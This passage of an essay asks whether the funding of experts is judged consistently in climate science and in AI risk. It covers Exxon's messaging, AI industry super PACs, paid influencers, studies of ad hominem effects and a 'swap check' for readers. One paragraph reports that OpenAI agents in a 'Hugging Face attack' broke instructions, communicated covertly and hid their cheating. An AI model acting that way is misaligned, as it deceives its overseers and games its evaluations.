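Soon replied that money had never motivated his research and that he had followed the disclosure rules as he understood them. As with Katharine Hayhoe's grant, the total is more than he received, because the Smithsonian took a share for overheads. But he had to raise his own salary from grants and Hayhoe did not, so he depended on his funders far more than she did.

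A defender of Soon could say that companies funded him because of views he already held. He was writing about the sun's influence on climate in the 1990s, and if government agencies would not pay for such work, he had to look elsewhere. That is quite possible, and it would be a case of selection, in which the companies kept a sceptic in the field without changing his mind. Defenders of climate scientists can't reject selection as an explanation of the consensus and then insist that Southern must have bought Soon's views. However, his dissent is poor evidence that researchers on federal grants are free to disagree, since he had received little federal money.

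The evidence that he is wrong about the sun comes from satellite measurements, not from any of this. Since 1978, they have shown no lasting rise in the sun's output while the planet has warmed.

### The $900 million figure

In 2014 the sociologist Robert Brulle published a study of 91 American organisations that oppose action on climate change. Their combined income averaged slightly over $900 million a year between 2003 and 2010. This is their total income, though people often quote it as the annual budget for climate denial. Brulle pointed out that not all of the money went on climate. The organisations include the Heritage Foundation and the American Enterprise Institute, which also work on taxes, health care and defence. He could trace about $64 million a year, or 7% of the income, to foundation grants, and those grants also paid for work on other subjects.

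Nobody knows how much of the $900 million was for climate. Counting a think tank's work on tax as climate denial is the same mistake as counting nuclear energy as climate science, so anyone who objects when critics make the second mistake should object to this figure too.

Brulle's finding about secrecy is more useful. Donors Trust and a sister fund pass money on without revealing who gave it. Their share of the foundation grants rose from about 3% to nearly a quarter over the period, so it became harder to trace who pays these critics.

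### What Exxon told the public

In October 1997, Exxon's chief executive, Lee Raymond, told an oil industry congress in Beijing that the Earth was cooler than it had been 20 years earlier. Surface thermometers showed that it was warmer, and Exxon's own scientists had begun to forecast warming about two decades earlier. In 1998, an Exxon representative helped the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobby group, draft a plan that defined victory partly as ordinary citizens recognising "uncertainties in climate science".

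In 2017 Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes compared the private and public messages in 187 documents from Exxon, Mobil and the merged company, including paid advertisements written to look like newspaper editorials. The companies accepted that humans were warming the planet in about 80% of the internal documents but only 12% of the advertisements, and they expressed doubt in 81% of the advertisements. ExxonMobil reasonably objected that the study compared Exxon's research with advertisements that were mostly Mobil's, although the two companies were separate until 1999. In 2020 Supran and Oreskes analyzed each company separately and concluded that both had misled the public.

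Critics of experts can rarely show what a funder privately believed, but in this case the company's own documents show it. Its advertisements cast doubt on a finding that the company accepted in most of its internal documents, so a reader learned almost nothing about the climate from seeing one (the likelihood ratio was close to 1). This is a much stronger case of capture than anyone has made against climate scientists, though it doesn't show that those scientists are reliable.

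### Leading the Future

The AI industry's largest political campaign is Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (American committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections). It started in August 2025 and campaigns for light regulation, with one national set of rules that overrides state laws. According to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026), the main donors are Andreessen, his partner Ben Horowitz and their firm, which has invested in OpenAI, who gave a combined $50 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna, who gave $25 million.

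The network had announced $50 million from the Brockmans, but the second $25 million, due early in 2026, never came. In June Brockman told OpenAI's staff that he had "no plans to donate more at this time" and felt terrible about the distraction the group had caused, as Stan (2026) reports in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*. Some employees had criticised the first gift as an attempt to block regulation. His withdrawal is weak evidence that he changed his mind about AI policy, because a donor who was just tired of colleagues' complaints would have done the same.

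The missing gift may help explain why totals for the network differ so much. NOTUS, a Washington news site, reported the committee's claim that it and its affiliates had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. But Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) found only $50.8 million in the official filings for the same period. The larger figure included nonprofits that do not file with the election regulator, and I suspect it also included pledges.

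The final accounts fit the filings better. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* puts the network's spending at $54 million at least. Subtracting that from the $75 million given by the largest donors leaves about $21 million. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports a little over $20 million in the bank after the November vote. This is only a rough check, because it leaves out smaller donors and running costs.

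Much of the money bought advertisements that made no argument about AI. The network planned to talk about subjects such as immigration and economic opportunity, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). These advertisements show what the donors want from Congress, but they aren't evidence about whether AI is dangerous or a reason to discount a computer scientist who thinks it isn't.

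### Paid influencers

Build American AI, the network's nonprofit arm, pays for messages about AI itself. In May 2026 Taylor Lorenz reported in *WIRED* that marketing agencies were offering influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting China's AI progress as a threat. Obsolete reports that she had received an offer herself. Earlier in the campaign, lifestyle influencers had praised American innovation. One post, from an account with 1.4 million followers, was labeled as an ad but did not name the client. The Insider's Russian-language report *Американская НКО оплатила кампанию в соцсетях в поддержку ИИ* found that a line naming Build American AI had since been added to the post.

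Sacks complained that rich donors were paying to make Americans afraid of AI, but here a group on the industry's side was paying to make them afraid of Chinese AI. Readers who discount the first message because of the money should also discount the second, though China's progress may still be a real danger.

Lorenz and Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that criticises AI companies, also connected Build American AI to two X accounts that appeared to be on opposite sides. One was called "Doomers are dumb", and the other, "John Doomer", posed as someone terrified of AI and used violent language. If Lorenz and Johnston are right, some of the most extreme alarm about AI online came from the camp that blames such alarm on philanthropists.

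Model Republic, the Midas Project's own publication, has since described a larger operation. *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* traced posts by more than 80 influencers to a marketing firm, Urban Legend, through tracking addresses hidden in their links. Most of the articles they promoted favoured the industry or the Trump administration's line, and some attacked "AI doomers". In most cases, payment for the posts is an inference, and only one post named Build American AI. The Midas Project takes a side in this dispute, but outsiders can follow the links themselves, so its motives matter less than if readers had only its word.

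OpenAI is linked to the campaign under a rule that counts every tie, but not under one that counts only the main payer. The company says it has given neither group any money or other support. Its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, helped set up Leading the Future, though he says he is not involved in running it now.

### Five authors' other jobs

Industry ties also appear in academic writing about AI policy. In 2024 seventeen researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, which argued that governments should require strong evidence of a risk before adopting policies that would be hard to reverse. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found that five of the seventeen had company affiliations that the article did not mention. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and others had co-founded companies such as Databricks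 and World Labs. In October 2024 the article gained a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but the note did not name them.

This is a clearer failure than the missing declarations in hurricane research, because the company ties certainly existed. But Casper and colleagues' phrase "conveniently hidden" seems too strong. A vice president's job at Meta is public knowledge, and a policymaker could have found most of these jobs with a quick search, though they should not have needed to.

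Demanding more evidence tends to delay regulation, which benefits the companies, so there is some reason to discount those five authors' support for the article. There is less reason to discount the other twelve authors' support. One of them, Dawn Song, had signed the extinction statement the year before, so she is unlikely to have wanted to dismiss the danger.

Casper and colleagues also set recent statements about AI beside old ones about tobacco and fossil fuels and ask the reader to guess which is which. The resemblance is striking, but it is weak evidence of bad faith, because a sincere scientist would use much the same words when the evidence really was thin. Tobacco companies asked for more research when the evidence against them was already strong, whereas the evidence on AI catastrophe is much thinner.

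### Anonymous donors on the safety side

The people campaigning for AI safeguards also hide some of their money. Public First Action, a nonprofit that supports a rival network of super PACs, can legally keep its donors' names secret under American law. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* calculated that at least $5.5 million had passed through the nonprofit to super PACs from donors it would not identify. Anthropic, its only publicly known donor, had barred the use of its gift in federal elections, so the money for the super PACs must have come from someone else. By contrast, Leading the Future's super PACs name their donors, although Build American AI does not.

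Anthropic's restriction also limits election spending less than it appears to. If Public First Action had planned to spend $5 million of its other donors' money on polls and events, Anthropic's gift could pay for those and free the $5 million for elections.

*Transformer*'s complaint is mild testimony against interest, since its publisher has depended heavily on Coefficient Giving and many readers would expect it to favour the safety campaigners. It noted that the nonprofit puts accountability and transparency at the top of its AI policy agenda. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley and one of the donors who gave openly to the super PACs, said the arrangement seemed "pretty standard" and that he wanted to counteract the industry's spending. Counteracting that spending is a reason to donate, but it does not excuse hiding who the donors are.

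The safety side is at least as well funded. Its network says it spent more than $63 million on the 2026 elections, compared with the $54 million known for Leading the Future. In a New York primary, the network spent about $15 million supporting Alex Bores, who co-wrote the state's AI safety law. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, and he lost. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) lists Dario Amodei as a $1 million donor to the network. Anthropic has now given the nonprofit at least $40 million.

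### Comparing like with like

In both climate science and AI risk, it is unfair to answer a charge about research grants by pointing to the other side's advertising, as people often do. Researchers, unlike advertisers, have to produce results that others can check.

| | Money for research and analysis | Money for campaigning |
|---|---|---|
| Climate scientists and their allies | Government grants | Foundation money for climate campaigns |
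| Their critics | Soon's contracts | Exxon's advertisements |
| People who warn about AI | Coefficient Giving's research grants | Public First Action |
| Their critics | Company salaries and shares | Leading the Future, Build American AI |

The consistency check works best when it compares research funding with research funding, or advocacy funding with advocacy funding. Sacks's complaint about "propaganda money" concerns advocacy, so pointing to Build American AI's influencers is a fair reply. It would be a poor reply to someone who suspects that grants have biased safety research. The think tanks in Brulle's study don't fit neatly into either category, since they publish analysis and also campaign.

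Asking who funds the critics gives no reason to discount those who take no money from either side. Even a paid critic's argument can be sound if others can verify it. In November 2018 Nic Lewis, a retired British financier who describes himself as an independent researcher, reported a mistake in a *Nature* paper on how fast the oceans were warming. The paper had greatly understated its uncertainty. Ralph Keeling, one of its authors, acknowledged the error and thanked him, and the authors retracted the paper in 2019, though other measurements still showed the oceans warming. Lewis had written for a think tank that opposes much of climate policy, but that had no bearing on whether the calculations were right.

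On AI, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that it makes no sense to estimate the probability of a catastrophe from very advanced AI, because there are no past cases to calibrate the estimate against. If they are right, the 5% median in Katja Grace's survey means very little, even if every respondent was honest and nobody had paid for the survey. Someone who disagrees has to explain how a forecaster could do better than guess, and knowing who pays Narayanan and Kapoor would not help with that.

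## Why the two charges are judged differently

Many people accept the funding argument against one field and reject it against the other. This can be reasonable, because climate science and AI risk differ in ways that affect how much the money matters, but it can also be a way to dismiss an unwelcome conclusion. It is often hard to tell which, because writers who compare the fields usually argue about whether the dangers are real and say little about who pays the experts.

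### Who accepts which charge

The Dossier's *The Same Prophets Who Sold You Climate Doom*, from June 2026, dismisses both alarms. It argues that climate campaigners predicted events such as an ice-free Arctic by dates that have since passed, and that some of the same people now predict disaster from AI. It does not claim that anyone paid them to make either prediction. Trump's post about the climate "HOAX" linked the two groups in much the same way. No prominent writer seems to have made the full funding argument against both fields, although plenty of people who distrust experts in general presumably believe it.

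*The Dossier* supports its view of AI with employment figures, including Anthropic's finding of "no systematic increase in unemployment" among the workers most exposed to AI. This counts against Senator Bernie Sanders's warnings about lost jobs, but it has no bearing on whether AI could escape human control. Anthropic also sells AI to employers, so it has an obvious interest in reassuring people about jobs, although the article presents it as having no wish to play AI down. Anyone who discounts Anthropic's warnings because of money should also discount this finding.

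Bill McKibben, who wrote one of the first popular books on climate change in 1989, takes both warnings seriously. He signed the 2023 statement on extinction from AI because, *The Dossier* quotes him as saying, people had ignored the early climate warnings and would be smart to think this one through. *Hold my (warm) beer* (McKibben, September 2026) describes AI as another existential crisis competing with the climate for attention. He doesn't discuss funding in either place, so he rejects the two charges only in the sense that they haven't stopped him from taking the warnings seriously.

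His argument depends on which precedent he picks. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) cites other precedents, such as past predictions of overpopulation and resource exhaustion, and concludes that modern societies have an appetite for predictions of technological doom. It concedes that each prediction needs its own evaluation. Its list is also weaker evidence than it looks, since no one would survive to record a prediction of human extinction that came true.

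One can reject both funding charges and both alarms. In Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, two writers who have spent much of their careers disputing environmentalists' predictions of catastrophe complain that arguments about companies' motives have crowded out analysis of the risk. They want to see the steps by which AI would cause a disaster. They expect real harm from people who misuse AI but find most extinction scenarios far-fetched.

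Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* comes closest to the view that only the AI warnings are suspect. It argues that AI companies have set the terms of the debate by promoting a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and that the companies now seem to believe it. The charge is about commercial interest, but it allows that the people giving the warnings are sincere. The article doesn't discuss who pays climate scientists.

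Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* describes a larger group of mostly left-leaning AI critics who responded to Jacob Coxon's resignation by saying the industry was just trying to scare people. Left-leaning Americans tend to trust climate scientists, so many of these critics probably accept only the AI charge. This is a guess about the group, and no named member seems to have defended both verdicts together.

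### Meyer's comparison and Robson's reply

The opposite combination appears in an exchange about Exxon. On 16 September 2026, Robinson Meyer, the executive editor of the climate and energy news site Heatmap, published *Climate Is Looming Over the AI Existential Risk Conversation*. He asks the reader to imagine a hugely important company whose products everyone wants, and a researcher there who becomes convinced that they could be catastrophic for humanity. The description fits Anthropic and Coxon, but Meyer then tells the story of Exxon. Its scientists concluded around 1980 that fossil fuels could be catastrophic, and its executives later cast doubt on that conclusion in public.

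Meyer also thinks the two cases are politically similar. Any agreement to control AI has to include China, and American negotiators have to persuade China that the proposals are not a disguised attempt to hold it back, which has long been a problem in climate talks. But he trusts the climate warnings more than the AI ones because he thinks the evidence for them is stronger. He calls climate change "a verifiable risk", because the physics is simple enough for Exxon's own scientists to have predicted the warming fairly well. Concern about AI, he writes, rests on "a story about exponential change and runaway growth". He does not accuse anyone of warning about AI for money.

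In a scornful reply, John Robson, a Canadian commentator who disputes mainstream climate science, objects that nobody can have hidden the climate issue, since politicians, journalists and oil executives have talked about it constantly for 30 years. He describes Exxon's campaign as a few newspaper advertisements, and argues that if such a small sum could undo decades of "lavishly-funded" activism, the activists never had a case. That does not follow, because the cost of making the public doubt a finding depends on how welcome the doubt is. A smoker, for example, may need only one advertisement to doubt that cigarettes cause cancer. Also, the money he complains about went to activists, so it is no reason to discount scientists' measurements.

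Robson does not make this complaint about people who warn about AI. He notes that many insiders, including Anthropic's leaders, have expressed concern, and suggests that some readers might take this as a sign that the AI risk is real, unlike the climate risk. He is therefore closer to accepting the charge against climate science alone than against both fields.

These examples do not divide neatly by party. In *Existential Risks in an Age of Science*, the philosopher Eric Schliesser (2026) observes that the people alarmed about the climate and those alarmed about AI form two almost separate groups. He thinks many societies associate the first group with the centre-left and the second with right-wing libertarians, but that these associations are not fixed. They may already be changing in the United States, where a Republican president has attacked both.

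### Anderson's criteria for non-experts

In 2011 the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson proposed a way for people without scientific training to judge scientific testimony. A layperson first assesses the experts' expertise, which Anderson ranks by how close their training and current research are to the question. The layperson then looks for warning signs of dishonesty, including faked data, misleading quotation and money from someone with a stake in the conclusion. The third step is to check whether the experts argue responsibly, for instance by sharing their data and answering objections instead of repeating refuted claims. Finally, the layperson checks whether the experts who pass these tests agree. Anderson tried the method on global warming and concluded that anyone with an ordinary education and access to the web could see that the experts deserved to be believed.

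Funding is only one of several warning signs on her list, and the two fields differ on the other criteria too. People who study the atmosphere are plainly the experts on what is warming it. It is much less clear who the experts on extinction from AI are. *Talking Points Memo* endorses a complaint by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, that most insiders who predict extinction know very little about the areas in which they expect it to begin. An engineer may know how a model learns to write code and have no idea how hard it is to spread a virus. (A virologist would have the opposite problem.)

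The fields also differ in how much their experts agree. The Korea Times' *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026) cites three large reviews, including the International AI Safety Report, as showing that experts do not agree on extinction scenarios. Anderson's method therefore gives a layperson good reason to accept that humans are warming the planet, but there is no comparable agreement about AI to accept. Someone could reach both verdicts without considering funding. The difference in agreement is a reason to trust the two fields' conclusions differently, but not to think that grants corrupt one field more than the other.

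### Separate funders and outside checks

One good reason to take the charge more seriously in AI is that AI safety work is funded by a few donors who share advice, whereas climate science is funded by separate governments in different countries. This difference is only partial, because most AI researchers probably don't depend on those donors, and most American climate scientists depend on Congress.

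Anderson's criteria would miss much of this difference, because they assess each expert's conflicts of interest separately. Ten researchers who share one donor would get the same mark for honesty as ten who each have a different donor.

Outsiders can also check much more of the evidence on climate change, such as temperature records, than of the evidence on AI risk. Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* points out that most people can't assess the most advanced AI systems themselves and have to trust the companies that build them. Anderson treats an unexplained refusal to share data as a bad sign. AI companies can often explain their refusals, since detailed instructions for making a model break into computers would help criminals, but their claims are still just as hard to check.

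Outsiders can't check what an AI company says about its unreleased models, so those claims deserve a larger discount, whether they are alarming or reassuring. The discount should be smaller for models the public can use, because independent researchers test them all the time.

### Measurements and forecasts

Meyer's contrast between a verifiable risk and a story is a version of the common argument that climate scientists measure something, while people who worry about AI only predict. Leah Stokes, who studies environmental policy at the University of California, Santa Barbara, makes a similar point. According to an article by Chico Harlan that the newspaper *Asharq Al-Awsat* carried in Arabic, she wrote that the threat from climate change, unlike the one from AI, is not hypothetical and is already killing people.

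She is right about the warming and many of its effects. But she describes climate change as an existential threat, and that is a forecast too, because the heatwaves that kill people today do not threaten civilisation. Harlan reports that earlier projections pointed to a possible 4°C of warming and that scientists now expect about 2.6°C under current policies. The projection fell partly because countries changed their policies, since warming depends on how much they emit, though someone who shares *The Dossier*'s view might call it another failed prophecy.

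Meyer goes too far in the other direction when he writes that AI concern does not rely on empirical observations. *Breakthrough Journal*'s account of the Hugging Face attack includes such observations: OpenAI's agents broke instructions, communicated covertly and hid their cheating. The two writers attribute this behavior to training that had rewarded undetected cheating and to a badly secured test. They may well be right, but their explanation doesn't settle whether a more capable system with similar training would do something worse.

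A forecast can also be well founded without any measurement of the outcome. In 1942, scientists on what became the Manhattan Project worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, which they could not safely test. *Homeland Security Newswire* recounts how Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated whether the reactions could release energy faster than the air would lose it, and found that the reactions could not. Their answer was a forecast about human extinction, but any competent physicist could check the calculation, whoever paid for it.

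The relevant difference is whether the field has an accepted theory connecting present observations to its predictions. Climate scientists have one for the link between carbon dioxide and temperature, and a less complete one for the damage warming causes. AI researchers have no accepted theory of how a system's behaviour in today's tests relates to that of a far more capable system. They can check some individual steps in their predictions. *Breakthrough Journal* cites a 2025 RAND study that ruled out extinction through an AI-triggered nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads, though such a war could still kill hundreds of millions of people or more. When nobody can calculate the answer, more depends on the expert's judgement, and a funder has more room to influence it.

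### Profit from denial or from alarm

If an AI company profits from alarm, that is a reason to discount its employees' warnings but not those of Exxon's scientists. Whether AI companies do profit depends on the company and the warning, so this justifies different verdicts only in some cases.

Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* argues that warnings of extinction are terrible marketing for AI companies, but that individuals who speak out can gain podcast appearances, book deals and jobs at campaign groups. A former employee can therefore benefit from a warning that harms their former employer.

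Even if AI companies do profit from alarm, that doesn't justify judging people outside them, such as a professor with a public salary, differently from climate scientists. People sometimes accept the charge against the companies and then discount everyone who is alarmed, which is like discounting a public university's tests of a drug because the manufacturer profits from selling it.

### Why the charge is persuasive

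Funding arguments also persuade people for reasons unrelated to their merit. *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims* (Barnes, Johnston and colleagues, 2018) compared attacks on a scientist with attacks on the scientist's evidence, first with 439 American college students and then with 199 adults from across the country.

Each participant read 12 scientific claims mixed with some distractors. Six of the claims appeared alone, and each of the other six came with a different attack. One claim, attributed to a "Dr. Martinez", was that a chemical in a foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers. For this claim, the attack on the evidence was that Martinez's study had no control group, and the conflict of interest was that he had been a paid consultant to the powder's manufacturer for more than eight years. Participants rated their attitude to each claim on a six-point scale,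 and the researchers compared the ratings of each attacked claim with the average for the same claim without an attack.

| Attack | Change among students | Change among adults |
|---|---|---|
| The study has a serious flaw | −0.63 | −0.57 |
| The scientist faked data in this research | −0.70 | −0.67 |
| The scientist faked data in an earlier paper | −0.79 | −0.93 |
| The scientist has a conflict of interest | −0.59 | −0.83 |
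| The scientist's degree is from a university with low standards | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| Other researchers think the scientist is sloppy | −0.15 | −0.12 |

Among the adults, a conflict of interest did roughly as much damage as a flawed study or fraud. The experiment does not show that it did more damage than a flawed study, because the differences among the first four attacks were not statistically significant. The two attacks on competence had no clear effect.

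The attacks should not have been equally damaging. A cancer study without a control group is close to worthless, because nobody knows how many people would have fallen ill without the powder. A study usually still has some value when the researcher has a consultancy. The participants may have given too much weight to the money or too little to the missing control group, and we can't tell which from the ratings.

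A critic who mentions money can therefore expect to persuade people about as well as one who has found a real mistake, without having to understand the research. This helps explain why funding arguments are popular, but not why people accept them in only one field. Barnes and colleagues deliberately chose invented or unfamiliar claims so that nobody would have a settled opinion about them, whereas most people who argue about climate change or AI already have one.

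### Who counts as an expert

A 2011 experiment by Dan Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman shows how people can judge an expert when they do have a settled opinion. The researchers first measured the values of about 1,500 American adults. Some favoured hierarchy and individual freedom from regulation, while others favoured equality and collective action. Participants then read about a fictional scientist who had a doctorate and a professorship from leading universities and belonged to the National Academy of Sciences. In one version he said that climate change was an established danger, and in another he said that the evidence was unsettled. The researchers asked everyone whether he was a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert.

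When the scientist warned of danger, the hierarchical individualists were more than 70 percentage points less likely than the egalitarians to call him an expert. When he said that the evidence was unsettled, the egalitarians were more than 50 points less likely than the hierarchical individualists to call him one. His qualifications were the same in both versions. The same pattern appeared with invented experts on nuclear waste and concealed handguns.

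This is not necessarily irrational. Someone with good reason to believe that the Earth is round should think less of a professor who says it is flat, whatever his qualifications. But the two groups can't both have had good reason for their opposite opinions about the climate, so at least one of them judged the expert by an opinion it held too confidently. The description of the scientist did not include who paid him, so the experiment doesn't prove that people treat funding the same way. It would be surprising, though, if a scientist's conclusion affected how people judged his credentials but not how they judged his funding.

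In *The Politics of Climate*, Funk and Kennedy (2016) asked about motives directly. Their Pew Research Center survey of 1,534 American adults, conducted in May and June 2016, had a margin of error of 4 percentage points for the whole sample.

| What influences climate research findings most of the time | Conservative Republicans | Liberal Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists' desire to advance their careers | 57% | 16% |
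| Scientists' own political leanings | 54% | 11% |
| The best available evidence | 9% | 55% |

The margin of error is wider for each of these groups than for the whole sample. For a group a quarter the size of the sample, it would be about 8 points, far too small to explain the 41-point gap over careers. In the same survey, only 7% of conservative Republicans thought concern for the public's interests usually drove the findings, according to Live Science's *Science of Disbelief*.

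People's views of climate scientists' motives varied with their politics and with how much they cared about the issue. The survey can't show which came first, and some Republicans may have stopped worrying about the climate because they had already decided that the scientists were careerists. General distrust of scientists explains little of this, since majorities in every political group had at least a fair amount of confidence in them. Ignorance doesn't explain it either, since Democrats who knew more about science were more likely to trust climate scientists' information, but Republicans who knew more were not.

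Wanting to advance one's career is also not quite the same as wanting to please a funder. A young scientist who proved that the sun was causing the warming would become famous. The 57% therefore includes people who suspect ambition in general, and it is probably higher than the share who would accept Rick Perry's claim about grants.

Nobody appears to have put the same question to Americans about people who warn about AI, although public opinion on AI itself has had a great deal of polling in 2025 and 2026. The survey would be easy to run. Each participant would read about one scientist, who studies either climate or AI and either warns of a catastrophe or says that the danger is exaggerated. In every version, a foundation that shares the scientist's view would pay for most of the research. Participants would say whether the money was a good reason to doubt the scientist, having earlier said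 how worried they were about both dangers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 10 percentage points between two versions, when about half of people say yes, the survey needs

15.7 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.1² ≈ 393 people for each version

Testing four versions would require about 1,570 people, slightly more than Pew surveyed in 2016, and comparing Republicans with Democrats would require more. If people objected to the funding mainly when they disliked the conclusion, that would be direct evidence that they use it as an excuse.

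### The swap check

A reader can do something similar alone before accepting or rejecting a funding argument:

1. Write down the funding facts without naming the field. Include who pays, how much of the expert's income it is, what the payer wants and whether the payer could influence the result.
2. Imagine the same facts in the other field, and decide how likely it is that the money swayed the expert.
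3. Reverse the expert's conclusion and the payer's wishes together, and decide again.
4. If the answers differ, name the fact that explains the difference.

A test of whether a reader treats funding consistently has to reverse the funder's interest along with the study's conclusion. If an oil company pays for a study that finds little warming, the reversed case is an environmental group that pays for a study that finds a lot. A reader can consistently trust an oil company's study more if it finds a lot of warming than if it finds little, because that result goes against the company's interest.

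The Horizon fellowships are a good test case. With the names removed, the case is that a billionaire with strong views about a technology pays, through a nonprofit, for staff who advise senators on laws about it. In the climate version, a billionaire who thinks global warming is exaggerated pays for fellows who work on energy bills. Some people who see nothing wrong with Horizon would probably object to those fellows, and some who object to Horizon would welcome them. A defender of Horizon might answer that the second billionaire could make money from weaker energy laws. That objection would be fair if he owned oil wells, so the comparison should use a billionaire who doesn't, or give the AI donor a similar stake.

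Robson's reply to Meyer does not easily pass the check. In both cases, a company's own researchers concluded that its product could be catastrophic. Robson allows that the AI researchers' concern may point to a real danger, but he gives the Exxon researchers' conclusion no weight. He could say that he disputes only the story of a cover-up, but what Exxon's researchers believed is the part that bears on the climate. They also had less reason to exaggerate than someone speaking to the press, because they were mostly writing for their employer.

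Meyer also treats the two groups of insiders differently, but he does better because he gives a reason. Exxon's scientists could calculate the warming from known physics, while nobody at Anthropic can calculate the chance of extinction. This reason would be just as good if each field had the other's funders.

The chance that the money swayed the expert should stay the same after a swap, but its effect on the evidence can differ. In the worked model, a 30% chance that a group's own payer had captured it cut the likelihood ratio of a climate group's yes from 4.25 to about 2.0, but that of an AI group's yes only from 1.4 to 1.2, because even an honest AI group's yes was weak evidence. A reader can therefore pass the check and still end up much surer about the climate than about AI. Putting the chance of capture at 5% for a climate scientist and 60% for an AI researcher with the same kind of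 grant would fail it, unless something else about the two cases explains the gap.

Someone who fails the check can become consistent by raising the lower figure or cutting the higher one, and the check can't show which is right. Someone who thinks every grant buys its conclusion would pass, and so would someone who thinks none does. Choosing a figure between those extremes requires evidence of what that kind of funder has done, such as the Cochrane comparison of drug trials.
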